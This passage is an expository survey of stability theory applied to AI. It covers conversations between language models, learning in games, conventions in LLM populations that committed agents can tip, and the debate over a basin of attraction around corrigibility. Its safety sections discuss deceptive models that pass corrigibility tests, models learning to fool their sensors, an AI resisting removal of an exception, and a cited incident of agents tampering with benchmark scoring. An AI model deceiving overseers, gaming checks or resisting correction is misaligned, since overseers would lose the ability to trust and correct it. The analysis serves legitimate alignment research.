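In the last row, the insertion at first displaced about 96% of runs, so roughly a fifth of those had returned by the end. The share of lasting escapes rose with the length of the insertion, as expected if longer insertions more often carried the text out of a region of attraction. Content also mattered at these large doses, where repeating one passage caused fewer lasting escapes (54–58%) than joining different passages.

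The memory rule explains part of the difference between the first two rows. With the shorter memory, the program deleted the inserted text within 10 to 15 steps, so the model could no longer build on it. With full memory, the inserted text stays in the state permanently, and the run can return only in the sense that new text again resembles the text from before the insertion. The stability Kaplanski measured therefore depends on both the model and the memory rule.

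In a paraphrasing loop, each output replaces the last, so the inserted text became the next state, and nearly every run ended in a different cluster. Kaplanski attributes this to the overwriting and not to a weak attractor. The same result would be expected if every sentence had its own cycle, since the model would keep paraphrasing the new sentence.

These results do not measure how quickly runs return, because they compare clusters only at the last step. Thirty steps may also be too few, since an apparent difference between large doses mostly disappeared when Kaplanski continued some runs for another 50 steps.

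Kaplanski also tested a dialogue in which the model played both a curious user and a helpful agent. After just five tokens of off-topic text, 62% of runs ended in a different cluster. Either such dialogues are very easy to divert, or undisturbed ones diverge almost as often. Only a comparison with undisturbed dialogues can show which explanation is right.

The spiritual state has had no comparable test, but one result bears on the size of its region of attraction. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached bliss in all five of Lopez-Sola and colleagues' conversations that opened with "Hello!". It did not reach bliss within 60 messages in any of three others that had the same instructions but opened with an arithmetic problem. The arithmetic openings may lie outside the region of attraction, or conversations that start there may approach bliss slowly.

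The next experiment is to interrupt a blissful DeepSeek conversation with the same arithmetic, once keeping the earlier spiritual text and once deleting it. If the conversation returned to spiritual talk only when that text was kept, the model might just be picking up a style from its context.

### Why conversations might end this way

One proposed cause is the amplification of small biases. Ko and Geiping attribute this idea to Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), which compares the spiritual state with chains of AI-generated pictures that end in caricature. In this account, each model returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies, and the increases compound. If every message were 20% warmer than the one before, 30 messages would multiply the warmth by 237. Because the warmth of language has a limit, the growth would level off and the conversation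 would settle at an extreme.

Ko and Geiping's debates fit part of this account. They used a language model to score the messages. Between the first three turns and the last three, average agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69 and positivity from 0.16 to 0.48. But negativity started higher than positivity, at 0.31, and fell to 0.13. If the models had only amplified the existing tone, the debates should have become more hostile. The models must also have their own tendency towards agreement, which amplification may strengthen.

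Opinions followed a different pattern from tone. When two copies of a model discussed a topic without assigned sides, their stated positions levelled off at values typical of that model instead of becoming more and more extreme.

The other proposed cause is *persona drift*, in which a model gradually departs from the assistant character its developer trained it to adopt. Ko and Geiping cite Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. They also cite Christina Lu and colleagues (2026), who identified an "Assistant Axis" in models' activations. Models drift along it in long conversations, particularly when the user is vulnerable or the subject turns to the model's own nature. Two copies of Claude talking to each other often turn to that subject within a few messages.

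Drift can explain why a conversation leaves the usual assistant style, but not why it reaches a particular end state, such as Sanskrit rather than a court case. In one version of the account, a model with no human partner falls back on whatever character its training reinforced most. The changes in end states between generations of Claude are consistent with this, since each generation was trained differently, but they are also consistent with conversations amplifying a different initial bias in each generation.

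An experiment could distinguish amplification from drift by editing one message to make it slightly warmer and measuring how much warmer the reply becomes. Amplification requires the reply's warmth to increase by more than the message's, while drift could occur without this. The experimenter would also need to let the models end the conversation, because copies of Opus 4 talking to each other in Anthropic's experiments usually stopped before the spiritual phase when they were able to.

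## Learning agents in games and populations of language models

Bidding programs and game-playing networks often keep learning while they interact, unlike two chatbots in conversation, whose weights stay fixed. Each agent's learning changes the problem that the others face. The state of such a system is the list of all the agents' strategies, and the update rule combines their learning rules.

For a single learner that takes small enough steps, the training loss is a Lyapunov function. With two learners this argument breaks down. Let one player choose $x$ to reduce a loss $f(x,y)$ while the other chooses $y$ to reduce a different loss $g(x,y)$. If both follow their gradients, the chain rule gives

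$$\dot f = -\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^2 - \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial y}.$$

The first term comes from the player's own learning and is never positive. The second comes from the other player's learning and can be positive and large enough to outweigh the first. If the players' interests are exactly opposed, so that $g = -f$, the second term equals $(\partial f/\partial y)^2$ and never helps the first player. In general, no single quantity falls for all players. Engineers often train agents separately anyway, treating the others as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this treatment is exact when the other agents are frozen and fails when they are also learning.

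### Games with a potential

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. Many learning rules reach one in *potential games*, where one function $\phi$ tracks every player's incentives. Let $c_i$ be player $i$'s cost, and suppose that only player $i$ changes strategy, which turns the profile $a$ into $a'$. Then

$$c_i(a') - c_i(a) = \phi(a') - \phi(a).$$

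For example, suppose two drivers each choose one of two roads, and a road takes 10 minutes with one car on it and 20 with two. Set $\phi = 30$ when they share a road and $\phi = 20$ when they don't. A driver who leaves a shared road saves 10 minutes, and $\phi$ falls by 10. The total travel time falls by 20, so $\phi$ is not the total travel time. If the drivers switch one at a time, and only when they gain, $\phi$ falls at every switch until they reach a Nash equilibrium.

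If both drivers leave the shared road at once, however, they end up sharing the other road and $\phi$ stays at 30. Whether $\phi$ works as a Lyapunov function therefore depends on the update rule as well as the game. When players adjust continuous strategies $x_i$ by gradient flow, they can all move at once without increasing $\phi$, because $\dot\phi = -\sum_i (\partial\phi/\partial x_i)^2$.

Few games have an exact potential, but every finite game splits into a potential part, a *harmonic* part that produces cycling, and a part that does not affect incentives. In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) use a score from 0 to 1 to measure how close a game is to a potential game. In their simulations, no-regret learners rarely converged in games that scored below 0.4 and mostly converged in games that scored above 0.6.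 Random games scored lower as the number of players or actions grew. Learning converged in first-price and second-price auctions but not in the all-pay auction, which has a low score and in which losing bidders also pay. The score is an empirical predictor, so it does not guarantee convergence in a particular game.

### Circling around an equilibrium

In the simplest game without a potential, one player chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. Gradient flow gives $\dot x = -y$ and $\dot y = x$, so

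$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2) = -2xy + 2xy = 0.$$

The players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. The equilibrium is therefore Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable.

Real learners take steps of some size $\eta$. If both move at once, the new squared distance is

$$(x-\eta y)^2 + (y+\eta x)^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, each step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so after 100 steps the pair is 1.64 times as far from equilibrium as at the start. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. If the players take turns, so that the second responds to the first's new $x$, the quantity $x^2 - \eta xy + y^2$ stays exactly constant, and the pair moves around an ellipse.

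The *extragradient method* makes the pair converge. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and then uses that gradient to move from the original point:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta(y_t + \eta x_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta(x_t - \eta y_t).$$

The look-ahead adds the terms $-\eta^2x_t$ and $-\eta^2y_t$, which pull both players towards zero. The squared distance is multiplied by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$ at each step, or 0.9901 at $\eta = 0.1$, so after 100 steps the distance is about 0.61 times its initial value. In this game the method is a contraction for every step size below 1.

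This was once a practical problem in image generation. *Generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, were the leading image generators until diffusion models overtook them. A generator network produces images while a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. In a minimal version, all real data equal 0, the generator always outputs $x$, and the discriminator gives an input $z$ the suspicion score $yz$. The discriminator is trained to raise the fake's score, $xy$, as far as possible above the real data's score of 0, and the generator is trained to lower it, which is exactly the game above. Real GANs often oscillated during training, and researchers tried extragradient steps among other remedies. The small game shows one way this can happen, but real GANs had many other sources of instability.

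Noise makes the circling worse. In *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) add random shocks of size $\sigma$ to gradient flow in the same game. The average squared distance from equilibrium then grows by $2\sigma^2$ per unit of time without limit, and the average time to get closer than the starting distance is infinite. In their comparison game, each player moves toward zero whatever the other does, so that $\dot x = -x$ and $\dot y = -y$ without noise. With noise, the average squared distance settles at $\sigma^2$. If the players start at distance 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the root-mean-square distance after 100 units of time is 1.73 in the first game and 0.1 in the second.

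The second game is *strongly monotone*, meaning that any two undisturbed trajectories approach each other at a fixed exponential rate or faster, as under a contraction. Lotidis and colleagues prove that in every strongly monotone game, noisy learning with a constant step size reaches a neighbourhood of the equilibrium in finite average time. The circling game has no inward pull to counter the noise.

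### Recurrence in zero-sum games

When players choose among a few actions, learning changes the probability of each action. In the *replicator dynamic*, which is the continuous version of a standard learning algorithm, an action's probability grows in proportion to how much better it does than the player's average. Consider matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If they show heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$, then

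$$\dot p = 4p(1-p)\big(q-\tfrac12\big), \qquad \dot q = -4q(1-q)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

The product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ stays constant along every trajectory, so play follows a closed loop around the equilibrium at $p = q = \tfrac12$. If play starts at $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$, each player's probability of heads oscillates between 10% and 90% forever.

Larger two-player zero-sum games behave similarly if they have an equilibrium that uses every action. The conserved quantity is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the equilibrium and current play, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025, *Disc Game Dynamics*). Play need not follow a closed loop, but it shows *Poincaré recurrence*: from almost every start, it returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The conserved quantity keeps play away from the edges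 of the strategy space. In suitable coordinates the dynamic also preserves volume, so a cloud of starting states cannot shrink, and in a bounded space it must eventually overlap its original position. An interior equilibrium therefore cannot be asymptotically stable, because a cloud of states around it would have to shrink to a point. In discrete steps, the players spiral outwards, as they do in the game of $xy$.

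Yet average play does converge. The equation for $q$ can be rewritten as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = -4\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

After a full loop, $q$ is back where it started, so the right side must average to zero and the average of $p$ is one half. The players' average strategies are at equilibrium, but their current strategies never get closer to it. As with the mixture of retrained models, the guarantee covers only play pooled over time. It is even weaker outside two-player zero-sum games, where Lechon-Alonso and colleagues note that it can allow outcomes made up entirely of actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does.

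### Conley's theorem and its catch

A theorem by Charles Conley guarantees a Lyapunov function for any continuous system on a compact space, such as a closed and bounded set of strategies, even for matching pennies. The function is constant on each *chain-recurrent component* and falls along trajectories everywhere else. Two states belong to the same component if the system can get from each to the other with the help of arbitrarily small jumps (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026, *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*).

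For the equation $\dot x = -x + x^3$ on the interval $[-1,1]$, the chain components are the three equilibria, and $x^2/2$ decreases along every trajectory between them. In matching pennies, small jumps can carry play from any loop to the next, inwards or outwards, so the whole strategy space is one component and Conley's function is constant everywhere. The existence of such a function is therefore not evidence that learning converges.

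Biggar and colleagues show that, for almost all games, there are learning rules that always reach a Nash equilibrium. One such rule picks an equilibrium and moves every player straight towards it, with the remaining distance as a Lyapunov function. But computing the direction is as hard as finding the equilibrium, which is a PPAD-complete problem, like finding a performatively stable model. They also prove that if a rule is easy to compute at each step and has a Lyapunov function that falls everywhere except at Nash equilibria, that function cannot also be easy to compute in all games, unless two complexity classes are equal. It is still unknown whether an easily computed rule could converge without such a function. They conjecture that it could not, unless PPAD problems are easy.

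### Where learning goes instead

Other researchers look for the attractors that learning does have. They draw a *preference graph*, whose nodes are the combinations of actions, with an arrow from one combination to another if a single player would gain by making that switch. A *sink equilibrium* is a group of nodes that can all be reached from one another, with no arrow leading out of the group. The drivers' game has two, one for each way of using separate roads. In matching pennies, the four combinations form a cycle, which is the only sink equilibrium.

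Such graphs are easy to search, and they limit where attractors of the replicator dynamic can be, because earlier work proved that every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium. In zero-sum games and potential games, each attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium and each sink equilibrium lies in an attractor. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) shows that this correspondence does not hold in general, using a two-player game that has two sink equilibria but only one attractor. It can fail because players who mix their actions can follow routes that the graph's arrows do not show.

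Some attractors are cycles. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley described a two-player game with three actions each in which a natural learning rule spirals away from the only Nash equilibrium and ends up repeating a sequence of six combinations of actions. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives an efficient eigenvalue test for whether learners will settle into a given cycle. The answer is the same for the replicator dynamic and for players who always move towards their best response. The paper also proves that a cycle which makes up a whole sink equilibrium, as in Shapley's game, is an attractor of the replicator dynamic. It is not quite a limit cycle, because each combination on it is an equilibrium of the dynamic and play stays near each one for longer on every round. In a related three-player game, the players can earn far more on the cycle than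 at the Nash equilibrium, so failure to converge to the equilibrium is not necessarily bad for them.

### Conventions among language models

Language-model agents usually interact without changing their weights, but they can remember earlier encounters. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how such agents agree on a name. In most of their experiments, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs, and each agent chose one of ten letters as the name. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent saw only its last five encounters, and the prompt did not mention a wider population.

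All four language models tested reached a population-wide convention, three of them within about 15 rounds. The classical *naming game*, a mathematical model of how people come to agree on words, matched how quickly coordination improved but did not predict which letter would win. The letters are interchangeable, so in the standard model each should win equally often, but some won much more often than others.

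This bias could arise even when individual agents had none. Choosing between Q and M with an empty memory, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. A bias appeared once agents had some history. After failing with M and then with Q, an agent chose M next 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third encounter, M had a clear advantage, and each success reinforced it.

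The researchers then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added *committed* agents that always used the other. The committed share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (1 agent out of 48) to 67% (16 out of 24), depending on the model and the letter. With Llama 3.1, the population abandoned the weaker letter even without committed agents.

Standard game theory predicts little of this. Because partners always receive the same score, the naming game is a potential game, and agreement on either letter is a Nash equilibrium. An agent that maximised its expected score would choose whichever letter more than half of its partners used, so only a committed majority could overturn a convention. Models of how agents adapt do better, and put the committed share needed between 10% and 40%. For people, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of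 social norms* (2024) reports that a naming game calibrated to the experimental conditions gave a threshold of about 25%, which experiments supported. Theory correctly suggested that a minority could tip a population of language models, but it did not predict how large that minority would have to be, or that some conventions would collapse without a committed minority.

### A stability analysis of a model population

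Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced the theoretical agent with measurements. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can be in 1,365 memory states. For each state, they recorded the probability that the model would choose each word. In a very large population, the fraction $x_k$ of agents with memory $k$ then follows

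$$\dot x_k = -x_k + \sum_{i,j} x_i x_j P_k(i,j),$$

where $P_k(i,j)$ is the chance that an agent with memory $i$ moves to memory $k$ after meeting an agent with memory $j$.

Agreement on either word is an equilibrium of this equation, and the eigenvalues of the linear approximation at that equilibrium determine whether it is stable. For most models and word pairs, one or both agreements were stable. When both were, the basins of attraction determined which word won. Simulations matched these predictions once the population was large enough, but the necessary size varied from 2 agents to about 10,000. Chance affected the outcome in smaller populations. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and in all runs at the largest. For Llama and the pair "less" and "more", both agreements were unstable, and large populations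 never reached a consensus.

This is a literal use of stability theory, with a defined state and a measured rule. It applies to copies of one model with a fixed prompt and two words, so a new prompt or model would require new measurements.

Committed agents act on such a population like a constant disturbance. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used a similar equation and found that the basin of the established convention shrinks as the committed share grows, at a rate that depends on the pair of conventions. In populations of a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Some changes were impossible at any share. An attacker could sometimes overcome these limits by first moving the population to a third word, although fewer than 10% of such indirect routes required less total commitment than the direct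 one. A convention that resists replacement by one alternative can therefore be vulnerable to another, so a single threshold does not measure its stability.

The threshold also depends on which agents interact. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated networks of 10,000 agents using the same measured probabilities. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest connections. Theory had predicted that hubs would matter most, but not that a sparse network would sometimes reverse which word won, or that Llama populations would agree on "young" or "old" only when agents kept meeting the same few neighbours.

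Real groups of agents interact in far more complex ways than agents in a game with two words and five remembered encounters. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring, which led to a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. We cannot infer from the game how stable that kind of cooperation is.

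### Opinions and committees

In the classical DeGroot model of discussion, each agent repeatedly averages its neighbours' opinions, so opinions never leave the range in which they started. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull towards each agent's initial opinion, like the linear model of a recommender's user. The evidence that these rules describe language models is mixed. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which the rules fit small groups and another in which agents failed to reach the consensus that DeGroot predicts. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) finds that the classical rules cannot reproduce its discussions and adds a hidden belief for each agent that keeps pulling on the agent's opinion. In this model, discussions settle on some mixture of the hidden beliefs.

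Some committees of models may not settle on a predictable outcome. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had five agents debate policy questions for 20 rounds and rate three options in each round. They removed all randomness, so that an exact rerun gave an identical transcript, and reworded or reformatted each question in 19 ways that preserved its meaning. The committees' average ratings drifted apart over the rounds, and the final decision often changed. One-shot independent judgments were often less sensitive to these changes, which suggests that discussion amplified the differences.

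The drift was measured by the estimated slope $\hat\lambda$ of $\ln D(t)$ from round 3 to round 20, where $D(t)$ is the average distance between runs. A positive slope resembles a positive *Lyapunov exponent*, the rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate in a chaotic system. In a separate test on commercial models, whose outputs varied slightly even when the prompt was the same, the slope for one question ranged from 0.022 for identical agents to 0.095 for a mixture of models. Over 17 rounds, the distance between runs would grow by a factor of about 1.5 at the lower rate and 5 at the higher.

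That is weak evidence of chaos, and Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. Chaos is well established for the replicator dynamic in some games, where the equations are known. In a committee, the ratings are bounded, so their distance cannot grow exponentially for long, and 20 rounds are too few to distinguish exponential growth from other kinds. Ordinary basins of attraction could produce the same pattern. For example, the system $\dot x = -x + x^3$ is not chaotic, but starts at 0.99 and 1.01 separate quickly because they lie on opposite sides of the boundary at $x = 1$.

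The divergence may also come from how the models generate text. With randomness removed, a model always picks the most probable token, so when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can switch the choice and abruptly alter the rest of the transcript. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) examines whether divergence in a committee begins at such near-ties. The committee's memory seems to sustain the divergence, whatever starts it. When Shimao and colleagues let agents see only 3 earlier arguments instead of 15, the slope fell for all four questions they tested.

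## The claim that alignment has a basin of attraction

Some AI safety researchers hope that a nearly safe AI system will tend to become safer, because it will help people correct it. If they are right, developers only have to start with a powerful system's goals inside a region of attraction, rather than get them exactly right at the first attempt. The state in this claim is the system's goals, or the design that produces them. The update rule is the process by which people and AI systems revise that design and build successors.

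### Christiano's argument

The argument began with the concept of corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) calls an agent corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control of it. Other researchers often use the word more narrowly, for a system that lets people switch it off.

An agent generally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences. If it has a distorted version of what its overseer wants, its successors will inherit the distortion and may add to it. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. Agents that start with many different errors would therefore move towards the overseer's actual preferences.

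This could hold even if each generation introduced new errors. If each generation halved the error it inherited and added a new one of 0.01, for example, the total error would settle at 0.02 instead of accumulating. Christiano adds that no single drift may be large enough to destroy the corrigibility itself, and that limit would mark the edge of the basin.

If an agent accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, the two could become adversaries if their values differ slightly. Christiano therefore favours an agent that follows the overseer's short-term preferences, which include the preference to be able to correct it. Such an agent doesn't need a deep theory of human values to predict that people want the off switch to work and don't want to be lied to. Christiano expects these predictions to improve as systems become more capable.

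Christiano compares such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam. He concedes that some small changes to a mind would still make it fall, and that designers would have to keep likely successors in the ravine-like part of the landscape. He calls his reasoning "not at all formal", and he does not define a distance between agents or estimate the basin's size.

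### What the basin surrounds

In *0. CAST*, the opening post of a series, Harms (2024) argues that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. An agent that also wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist any modification that would make it worse at curing cancer. Harms argues that corrigibility is almost unique among useful goals in giving an agent no reason to protect the goal from modification, so an almost corrigible agent should help with its own correction. But Harms also suspected that learning might make such an agent less corrigible, and did not know which effect would be stronger, so the sign of the net rate, in stability theory terms, was unknown.

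Roger Dearnaley puts the basin around alignment itself. According to Dearnaley's *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, a sufficiently capable AI is inside the basin if it accepts four propositions:

1. Fallible people engineered its goals, so the goals may be wrong.
2. Those people would want its goals to match theirs.
3. For a constructed agent, that match is the correct design specification, and any mismatch is a defect.
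4. When its wishes conflict with people's wishes, it should do what people want.

Dearnaley asked GPT-4 whether people would want a misaligned AI to correct its goals, and took its reassuring answer as a sign that the model was already inside the basin. The answer is weak evidence of that, because a model can know the first two propositions and still not act on the fourth, which is a motive, and because a deceptive model would give the same answer.

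In a longer post, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, Dearnaley breaks convergence into three requirements. The AI must stay willing to change its goals for as long as they are wrong, the process of change must aim at human values, and repeated changes must make net progress without leaving the basin. The third requirement is close to a definition of convergence, so a proof of convergence would have to establish it.

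In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai (2022) asked whether the overseer's values would converge as well. An overseer may give too much weight to an ideology, refuse to hear arguments against it, or adopt new technologies that damage their judgement. The overseer and a corrigible AI then form an agent with those distorted values. This combination seems to be safe only if there is a second basin around the overseer's true values. But if that basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could benefit from it too, so corrigibility loses some of its advantage.

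One commenter replied to Dai that the basin is probably thin in some dimensions and thick in others, and that careful developers might stay inside it by building a system that works out values roughly as people do and looks for mistakes in its own reasoning. Dai doubted that humanity would be so careful, given how few people study the question. Another commenter pointed out that people and AI would shape each other over generations, which could produce several stable outcomes. Each step might seem reasonable to people at the time and still lead to an outcome that people today would reject. The bank whose predictions make every borrower default has the same problem, because no error shows up inside the loop.

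### Nearness in behaviour and nearness in design

In November 2025 Harms added a note to the series warning that the basin metaphor hides how brittle the process could be. The metaphor arranges agents by how corrigible they are, with perfect corrigibility at the bottom of the bowl. But engineers change designs, and a small change to a design can make a large difference to corrigibility. Conversely, if neural networks could come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it, the last small improvement in behaviour would require a completely different architecture.

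Suppose we use a design's distance from perfect corrigibility as a Lyapunov function $V$. The designs with small $V$ may be scattered rather than grouped in one region around the target, so an update that lowers $V$ a little may leave the design with no path to $V = 0$. A large revision could also carry the design across the basin's boundary in one step, as can happen with discrete-time controllers.

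Nobody has a usable $V$ either. Harms proposed a formal measure of how well an AI empowers a person, which compares outcomes when the person's actions do and do not reflect their values. The measure turned out to reward an AI for wrecking the world exactly when the person's actions do reflect their values, as they normally do.

Harms still considers corrigibility a better target than human values, because a near miss might be recoverable. A later reviewer of the series agreed that the metaphor is too strong, but argued that a weaker and less reliable tendency towards correction would still be valuable. That seems right, though a tendency that sometimes fails supports a much weaker conclusion than a region of attraction. Engineers might also find that they can always improve corrigibility in small steps, but Harms regards this as a significant extra assumption.

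### What testing leaves behind

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) objects to the correction process itself. Gillen compares it to building a new kind of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. Tests soon reveal leaks and drag, which the builders fix. More tests on the lake provide no information about the remaining faults, so the builders then need a theory of storms, rust and metal fatigue.

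For an AI, the equivalent of the storm is a long period of research in which it learns from experience, improves itself and thinks hard about what it wants. A person can follow a habit for years and drop it on first examining it. An AI could similarly pass every test of corrigibility because of habits it would abandon on reflection. Machine learning adds another difficulty, because the easiest way to remove a fault is to train against examples of it. This may remove the cause, or it may only teach the model to pass the test, and then the developers lose their evidence of the fault. Gillen concludes that the iterative path is "near guaranteed to fail".

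Commenters and Gillen argued over several replies:

- An AI might notice its goals shifting and warn its developers before the shift is complete. Gillen accepts that this can happen but expects many changes to be too fast, because a belief can change as soon as attention turns to it. A commenter answered that people who lose their religion usually do so in stages. Gillen agreed that the comparison was decent and that catching the process midway sometimes works.
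- Dearnaley expects a more capable AI to do more of the correcting itself. Gillen answers that the AI, too, would only be speculating about conditions it has not yet met.
- Better tools for reading a model's internal states could reveal faults that behaviour doesn't. Gillen agrees that they improve the odds, but thinks that the benefit levels off quickly once the visible faults are gone.

Dearnaley and Gillen also disagree about how long deference would last. Dearnaley's AI defers because it is uncertain about human values, and it should reconsider its conclusions about them whenever people give it strong evidence of a mistake. Gillen objects that such an agent stops being correctable after enough updates, whereas corrigibility should survive the designers' mistakes. If deference fades too fast, it would leave a permanent error, as happens when generative models train on their own output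 and the share of real data falls too fast.

Gillen estimates the risk by imagining designs that would pass every test and fail later. Gillen admits that this method can overestimate the risk, because it rewards inventing far-fetched faults, or underestimate it, because people overlook real ones. The argument strongly supports the claim that passing tests is insufficient. It gives much less support for near-certain failure, which depends on how much the conditions in deployment differ from those in testing.

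### Whether many dimensions make attraction unlikely

Another objection is that a network with a million weights can change along a million dimensions, and for it to sit in a basin, something has to pull it back along every one. If each direction independently had a 99.9% chance of being stable, the chance that all were stable would be 37% for 1,000 directions and 0.005% for 10,000.

Defenders reply that the directions are not independent. The rule $x_{t+1} = \tfrac12 x_t$ is a contraction in any number of dimensions, because one mechanism corrects them all. The objection's reasoning would also imply that no AI can stay dangerous, since it would have to stay dangerous along a million dimensions. Defenders add that the changes are not random, because an intelligent agent chooses many of its own modifications, and one that wants to remain corrigible would avoid those that threaten its corrigibility.

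The critics' best answer is that training can lower a loss along billions of dimensions at once only because the computer can calculate the loss, and nobody can calculate corrigibility. A corrigible model and a deceptive one can take the same actions and receive the same loss, so the correction would have to come from the AI monitoring itself, and a change to the AI could damage that monitoring too. Whether the basin exists therefore depends on whether the correcting mechanism detects errors in every dimension, and not only on how many dimensions there are.

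Two examples from this debate show why "almost corrigible" is ambiguous. An AI that obeys only polite requests is easy to repair, because its overseer can politely ask it to obey all requests. An AI that obeys every request except one that would harm Amazonian frogs might look more than 99.9% corrigible, since the exception hardly ever comes up, but it would resist any attempt to remove that exception. The second AI ordinarily behaves more like a fully corrigible one, but only the first is in the basin of attraction.

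### Alignment as feedback control

In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed that developers should supply the restoring force themselves during *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself or its successors. Much of the older theory assumed that people must give the AI exactly the right values before this process starts. Millidge compares that to sending a rocket to Mars by choosing a perfect launch angle and never steering. Turbulence would ruin such a plan, and real spacecraft arrive because they measure and correct their deviation from course.

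Feedback of this kind tolerates a poor start and an inaccurate model of the system, and a controller can be far simpler than what it controls, as a thermostat is. Millidge lists what it would need in the case of AI:

- *Sensors*, such as behavioural tests and interpretability tools, which cover as many independent kinds of misalignment as possible.
- *Actuators*, such as further training or direct edits to the model's activations, which at least push in a known direction.
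- A *target*, with a way to calculate the deviation from it.
- *Short delays* between a deviation and its correction.

The last item is easy to underestimate. As an illustration, let an error grow by 10% per round while a controller subtracts half of the error it measured $d$ rounds ago:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t - 0.5\,x_{t-d}.$$

With no delay, the error shrinks by 40% per round, and with a delay of two rounds it still dies out. With a delay of three, the controller keeps reacting to errors that have since changed, and the error oscillates with growing amplitude. Millidge suggests pausing the AI after every round of improvement until the tests and corrections are complete, which would remove the delay if developers were willing to wait.

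In Millidge's plan, the controller creates the basin, so alignment does not need one of its own. The basin lasts only as long as the controller works. A well-aligned starting model would help, because it would not work against the correction. The rocket analogy is weakest on this point, since a model might recognise its sensors and learn to give them the desired readings, which a rocket cannot do.

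Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, makes a broader case that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware through training and behaviour to society, and wants researchers to specify which layer each safety method measures and controls. One example joins two layers:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top w_t + v_t.$$

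Here $w$ is the model's weights, $u$ is the training update, $y$ is a measured safety score, and $\xi$ and $v$ are noise. The standard tools of linear control yield an optimal update, given a set of target weights $w^*$ and the vector $c$, which describes how the weights determine the score. Perrier presents this as a toy model, and nobody knows $c$ or $w^*$ for a real language model. The example does show precisely why relying on the score alone is dangerous. Any change in $w$ at right angles to $c$ leaves the score the same, so the controller would let noise accumulate in every direction except along $c$.

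### A model with a visible and a hidden error

A two-part toy model makes the disagreement more exact. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. Let $a$ be the error that tests detect and $b$ an error that they miss. Correction halves the first in each round, while the second grows by 10%:

$$a_{t+1} = 0.5\,a_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = 1.1\,b_t.$$

| Round | Visible error $a$ | Hidden error $b$ |
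|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.026 |
| 25 | 0.00000003 | 0.11 |
| 49 | Practically zero | 1.07 |

After ten rounds the developers have removed 99.9% of the error they can see, but the hidden error passes 1 after 49 rounds. Control theorists call the hidden error an unstable, unobservable mode. It does not show up in the sensor readings, so no controller that relies on those sensors can stabilise it. A system is *detectable* if every unobservable mode decays to zero on its own.

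Christiano and Dearnaley in effect claim that the AI will notice $b$ and report it, which would make it visible. Gillen claims that some $b$ will remain hidden until it is large. The dispute about dimensions concerns how many such errors there are and whether one mechanism can reach them all. Millidge wants enough sensors that few of them go undetected.

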